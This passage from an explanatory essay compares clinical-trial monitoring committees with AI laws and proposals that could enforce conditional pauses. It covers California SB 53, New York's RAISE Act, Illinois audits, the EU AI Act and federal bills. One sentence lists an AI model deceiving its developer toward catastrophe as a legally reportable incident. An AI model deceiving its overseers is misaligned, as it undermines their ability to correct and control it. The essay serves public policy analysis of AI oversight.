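Clinical trials offer a closer parallel to a conditional pause. Researchers decide in advance what results should stop a trial. In many large trials, neither the doctors nor the patients know who is receiving the new drug, and the sponsor (the company or agency responsible for the trial) does not see how the groups compare. A data monitoring committee of outside doctors and statisticians meets at agreed points, examines the comparison in private, and recommends whether the trial should continue.

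The committee needs a stopping rule because repeated checks make false alarms more likely. If a drug has no effect, a single test at the usual 5 per cent level will wrongly indicate an effect in one of every 20 trials, on average. If the committee tests once halfway through and again at the end, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 8 per cent. In 1979, the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed requiring much stronger evidence at the early checks. With two checks, the difference between the groups has to exceed about 2.80 standard errors at the halfway point and 1.98 at the end. A standard error is the typical size of a difference that arises by chance. This method keeps the overall rate of false alarms at 5 per cent.

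Suppose that by the halfway point 500 patients have taken the drug and 500 a placebo, and that 60 have died on the drug and 40 on the placebo. The death rates are 12 and 8 per cent, a difference of 4 percentage points. The standard error is

√(2 × 0.10 × 0.90 / 500) = 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points.

The difference is therefore about 2.1 standard errors, below the boundary of 2.80. If 70 patients had died on the drug, the difference would be about 3.0 standard errors and would cross the boundary. Many committees use a lower boundary for harm than for benefit, since they don't want to wait for near certainty that a drug is killing people. Such a committee might stop the trial at 60 deaths.

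These committees do stop trials that insiders expected to succeed. In 1989, the monitoring board of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial in the United States found that more patients were dying on two heart-rhythm drugs than on a placebo. Doctors were already prescribing the drugs widely, believing they would save lives. The board recommended that the trial stop using both drugs, and the organisers did so.

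A clinical trial's monitoring committee usually has no veto. The sponsor typically appoints and pays its members and makes the final decision. But if the sponsor ignored the committee's advice that a treatment was unsafe, an ethics board could withdraw its approval, a regulator could halt the trial, and injured patients could sue. The committee can be effective with only an advisory role because others can enforce its advice.

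An AI company could adopt the same order of events. Before training a model, it could agree on the tests and pass marks with an outside evaluator. The evaluator would run the tests and send the results to the board and the chief executive at the same time, so management could not reinterpret the pass mark before the board had seen the score.

The statistical methods of drug trials are harder to apply to AI. A trial counts deaths among hundreds of similar patients and compares them with a group that did not receive the drug. A company trains only a few frontier models a year, each different from the last, and it cannot wait for catastrophes to happen and then count them. Repeating a test many times shows how often a model passes, but not how well the test predicts harm outside the laboratory. The company also cannot avoid seeing the results the way a trial sponsor can, because its engineers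 test the model throughout training.

A drug company also has reason to respect its committee because it will later need a regulator's permission to sell the drug. OpenAI needed no such permission to release Astra.

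## Which duties does the law add?

At the start of December 2026, an American company did not need a regulator's permission to train or release a frontier AI model. But several laws require companies to publish safety frameworks, and some penalise a company that breaks its own. How much a law adds to a promise to pause depends on whether it sets a capability threshold, who reviews the company's judgment, whether anyone can order the company to stop, and whether the company pays a penalty for weakening its framework.

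### California's fine for breaking a promise

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), its main duties apply to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish and comply with a framework that describes how they approach ten subjects, including the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities. The state doesn't set those thresholds.

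Another of the ten subjects is the use of third parties to assess risks. The company must describe its approach, but the law does not require it to hire anyone. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, a July 2025 draft would have required yearly outside audits of whether developers followed their own protocols. That requirement, which is not in the enacted law, would have started in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow.

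If a company fails to comply with its own framework, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. Before the law, a company that broke its framework's promise to pause risked only embarrassment.

The fine is small compared with the cost of pausing. Anthropic has to pay $70.7 billion in commitments in the year to September 2027, or about $194 million a day. A $1 million fine equals a little over seven minutes of those payments. A lawsuit could still hurt a company much more than the fine, because customers and investors would learn that the state believed the company had broken its promise.

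The company can also change the promise. It must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of making a material modification to its framework, but the law does not penalize it for weakening the framework. Zhu points out that the law does not define a material modification or require the company to list each change. The deadline is also looser than Anthropic's own, which requires a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to be public by the day it takes effect.

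The law also doesn't require a company to announce promptly that a model has crossed a threshold. The company must publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It sends confidential summaries for models it uses internally to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The law requires faster reports only for "critical safety incidents". These mostly involve deaths, injuries or harm on a catastrophic scale, but they also include a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Anthropic's finding in November that it had met its research threshold was not such an incident.

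The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. It also protects employees responsible for managing critical risks if they report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It doesn't extend this protection to reports made to outside evaluators, so the former OpenAI employees who believe they lost their jobs over contact with evaluators might have to rely on other employment law.

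### New York's registration rule

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and copies most of California's law. As in California, companies choose their own thresholds and can change their frameworks if they publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. They must report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

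New York's legislature passed a stronger bill in June 2025, which would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law has no such ban. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also lowered the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million and $30 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version omits the third-party audits included in earlier drafts.

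Under the law, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, not the safety of its models. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

The office could become more important over time. It can require companies to report or publish more, and it charges large developers for its running costs. That steady income could let it hire people who understand the frameworks it receives. It would still need a new law before it could block a model for being dangerous.

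### Auditors from 2028

Illinois became the first state to require outside audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* (SB 315) defines a safety framework in the same words as California's law. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Each large developer will then have to hire an independent auditor every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and assesses its internal compliance controls. The auditor must also have technical expertise in AI safety. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from company self-reporting to independent verification.

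How much the audits achieve will depend on how auditors interpret compliance. They could check only that a company ran the tests it promised, which would be a procedural review. Assessing whether those tests could have found the danger would come much closer to external review. The description of the duty fits the narrower reading better, although the requirement for technical expertise would make little sense if auditors only had to check paperwork.

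California has meanwhile begun to regulate those who assess AI models. On 9 September 2026, the governor approved SB 813, an act on "independent verification organizations" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), and also signed AB 1405. CIO Dive reports that SB 813 sets out how these organisations can assess AI models for compliance with state law, and that AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity. Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, said in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that California was leading because Washington was unable or unwilling to.

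As described, the two laws set rules for assessors but do not require any developer to hire one. They could still help by enlarging the small pool of reviewers. For example, a company in Illinois could use California's register to find an auditor.

### When the law rewards a weaker framework

A law that holds companies to their own frameworks gives them a good reason to make weaker promises. Suppose two companies train equally dangerous models. One has promised not to release such a model until outside experts have tried and failed to break its safeguards. The other has promised only that its executives will consider whether the safeguards are adequate. If both release their models with the same flawed safeguards, the first company has broken the law and the second probably has not.

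The law can also discourage candour. In 2024, Anthropic admitted missing an evaluation deadline by three days. If that deadline had been in a framework covered by SB 53, the company could have been admitting a violation. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise companies to put fewer deadlines in their frameworks.

Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy and wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties. If only the compliance framework counts under SB 53, Anthropic may not face a penalty for breaking a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy. It would still have to avoid misleading the public about how it manages catastrophic risk, including in statements about either document.

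Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, called the compliance framework a weaker alternative to the voluntary policy. In a list of criticisms that Mowshowitz reprints, he wrote that it contains "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use. Calvin could be right even if Anthropic meets this requirement, because a company can describe its approach without promising any particular action.

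For automated research, a binding promise would matter most when applied to internal use. A model can speed up the development of its successors for months before the public can use it, and Anthropic based its November determination partly on models it had not released.

Dario Amodei replied to Calvin and, according to Mowshowitz, defended the compliance framework as necessary for flexibility. This is a reasonable concern, since a legal document that fixed every test in 2025 would have required some useless tests by 2026. But Anthropic could have kept its choice of tests flexible and still made a binding promise to test each internal model and restrict it if the results were bad.

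The compliance framework is also harder to track than the voluntary policy. Zhu found that the framework's changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but that Anthropic had removed the three earlier texts from the framework's site, so readers can't compare the versions themselves.

### What the European Commission can do

The European Union's AI Act avoids part of this problem by imposing duties that apply however little a company promises in its own framework. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' figure. The developer must evaluate such a model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

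The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a company can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, while Meta refused. Signatories define their own levels of acceptable risk and agree to develop, release or use a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, which amounts to a conditional commitment to pause. They also agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator.

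The signatories must also send the EU's AI Office each update of their framework. Like California, the EU does not require them to identify every changed commitment, as Zhu notes. A regulator can find the changes by comparing versions, but ordinary readers may not be able to if parts of the text are confidential.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents from a developer. If those are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can include the source code. It can then require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw it from the market. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of $50 billion, that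 is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

The Act also lets the Commission make a company's promise legally binding if the company offers it in response to a concern the Commission has raised. For example, a company under investigation might offer to keep a model off the market until it has fixed a filter. Once the Commission has accepted that offer by a formal decision, the company cannot cancel it by publishing a new framework.

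These powers have limits. A developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before a release, so the Commission will often act after a model is already in use. Withdrawing a model from Europe also doesn't stop its developer from training a successor in California. The Act applies much less clearly to a model that never leaves the company.

| Law | Does it set a capability threshold? | Who reviews the company's judgment? | Can anyone order a stop? | Is there a penalty for weakening the framework? |
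|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No, the company sets its own | No outside review required | No | No, if the company publishes the change and a justification |
| New York RAISE Act | No, the company sets its own | No outside review required | Not on safety grounds | No, if the company publishes the change and a justification |
| Illinois SB 315 | No, it follows the other states' approach | An independent auditor checks compliance from 2028 | The auditor cannot | The audit covers compliance, not whether the framework is strong |
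| EU AI Act and Code | Only a computing threshold, and companies set their own risk levels | The Commission or experts it appoints | The Commission, for the EU market | Not directly, but the legal duty to reduce risk remains |

### Orders, accords and bills in Washington

The federal government had no equivalent law by December 2026. In June, President Trump signed an executive order that, according to Geo News (2026), gives the government 30 days to conduct a preliminary review of the most powerful American models before their release. Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official, writes in The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* that the order calls on companies to provide access. Neither account mentions a power to refuse a release.

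The White House accord of 29 September added promises about internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that a single company breaking its voluntary commitments could endanger the public.

The FRONTIER Act would go further. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House of Representatives in July. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that a new under secretary of commerce could license independent organisations to assess AI companies. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict development by a company whose actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", and a company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties. *What AI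 labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that the bill, which OpenAI supports, would also require developers to have embedded evaluators. Congress had not passed the bill by the start of December.

The word "imminent" limits the power to stop development. A conditional pause is meant to begin while the danger is still some way off, so there is time to build safeguards. OpenAI restricted work on Astra because it could not rule out a dangerous capability. The commerce secretary would presumably need much stronger evidence to stop development, and with self-improving AI might not have it until it was too late to act.

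Anthropic wrote its own bill, and a draft leaked in October. According to Mowshowitz, it resembled the FRONTIER Act, with some provisions tougher and others softer. He was not sure it would be better than no bill, because it would have displaced so much state law. Calvin objected that some of its wording seemed intended to stop states from blocking dangerous models, and that it set an extremely high bar for federal intervention.

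The draft was hard to reconcile with Anthropic's public position. In Semafor's 2025 article *CEO of Anthropic warns against AI deregulation*, Amodei had opposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules as "far too blunt". According to Mowshowitz, Amodei accepts that Anthropic could have handled the draft better. Amodei also pointed out that Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than California passed.

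In late November, Amodei called for a much stronger law. He now wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they follow the new rules. Mathur reports that Amodei's proposal would let regulators block internal training and deployment as well as commercial releases. A company could not train or deploy a model that had crossed certain capability thresholds unless its safety and security had improved to match. This would make a conditional pause a legal requirement for the whole industry, nine months after Anthropic withdrew its own promise to pause alone.

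The proposal fits Anthropic's collective action argument, since a law would bind its rivals too. Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at the legal think tank LawAI, agrees with much of it but doubts that Anthropic will fight for it. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), he notes that the only federal bill the company had promoted was the October draft, which did little of what Amodei describes. As a test, he suggests that someone write the strong bill and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it.

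Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed permanently outlawing "superintelligent" AI and pausing advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. Their pause, like the one the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023, would begin regardless of test results.

### A standards body run with the industry

In July, Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed instead that an American-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) test frontier models. American brokers fund FINRA, a private organisation that can fine or expel them. By September, Rubio-Licht reports, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test models before release.

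An industry body could pay specialists more than a government agency could, and update its tests without waiting for Congress. Ramos objects that companies would have too much influence over how the body was run and financed. The comparison with FINRA partly supports her, because most brokers who deal with the public have to join FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. If AI companies could leave their standards body after an unwelcome verdict, it would constrain them little more than policing themselves would.

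Elon Musk suggested that companies, including several from China, test one another's models. Competitors would have the skill to find faults and a strong incentive to report them. But they would also have an incentive to exaggerate, and few companies would want to show a rival their unreleased models.

### The case against requiring approval

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei gives one of the better arguments for having waited to impose binding rules. He recalls that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how to test for them. Rules written then could have created useless paperwork while missing the real dangers, so Anthropic supported transparency laws first. He thinks the evidence has since become strong enough for binding rules, and compares the system he wants to aircraft certification.

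But the tests are still immature. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that case-by-case approval will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. They fear companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that ten of every 100 new models are dangerous, and that a regulator's tests catch six of these but also wrongly block nine of the 90 safe ones. Nine of the 15 blocked models are then safe, which would anger their developers. But the rule is still worthwhile if the harm from releasing a dangerous model is more than 1.5 times the harm from blocking a safe one, since 6 × 1.5 = 9. That condition is easy to meet if a dangerous model could cause a catastrophe.

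The four dangerous models that get through are the bigger problem. If official approval makes customers and developers so careless that each of these models does two and a half times as much harm as it otherwise would, the total harm is the same as if all ten had been released untested. A regulator could reduce this danger by publishing what its tests could not rule out. It could also approve a model for limited use, or withdraw approval when new evidence appears.

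Opponents of regulation also worry about capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) argues that large firms can afford compliance and influence the standards, which protects them from new competitors. It cites OpenAI's decision to withhold the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, when Amodei was its research director, over dangers that now look exaggerated. The state laws partly address the concern about competition by limiting their heaviest duties to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. That doesn't prevent the largest companies from shaping the tests, so it matters who pays and assigns the testers.

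A government with the power to block models could also abuse it to favour companies it likes. This is a concern for Anthropic, which clashed with the Department of War in 2026. Amodei would limit the power to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the others. He also wants safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. One obvious safeguard would be a right to appeal to a court, although an appeal could take longer than the useful life of a model.

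Delay is another drawback. Amodei complains in the same essay that a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process. An AI regulator could become slow too. A fixed deadline would help, but the law would have to specify what happens if the regulator misses it. An understaffed regulator would approve models by default if companies could then release them, and would hold up the whole industry if they had to keep waiting. Ramos thinks that even the 30-day reviews in the June order would require massive public expertise, so either rule would need a well-funded agency.

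The risk of breaking antitrust law is a stronger argument against voluntary pauses than against mandatory ones. If the leading AI companies agreed among themselves to stop training, a court might treat the agreement as a conspiracy to restrict supply. Ramos raises this doubt about Amodei's earlier call for the industry to coordinate. Companies that each obey a government order have not made such an agreement, so the antitrust risk gives careful companies a reason to want a law.

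The argument with the most political support is that slowing down would give China a decisive advantage, as American officials have repeatedly argued. Trump has called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". Anthropic accepted in June that a slowdown would have to include several companies in several countries, and that everyone would need a way to verify it. It thought verification would be harder than in nuclear arms control, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

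How much delay the United States can accept depends on its lead. Amodei puts the usual gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months. A 30-day review of each release would take up a small part of that, especially if the company kept working on its next model during the review. He proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build its successor, and that wait would recur with every generation. With three generations a year, even the shorter wait would add up to 180 days, about equal to his lower estimate of the lead. The actual loss would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models in the meantime.

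Amodei wants to protect the American lead by blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cutting off Chinese users' remote access to data centres. If these controls work, American companies will have time for longer reviews. Otherwise, reviews will put more of that lead at risk, and the pressure to approve models quickly will grow.

Some critics think Amodei's proposals are too weak even with these measures. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the AI safety nonprofit CivAI, said nothing in the proposals would stop AI progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today". Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology had told Rubio-Licht in September that outside testers cannot change a company's behaviour unless someone also sets standards, passes on failed results and makes the company fix the problems the testers find.
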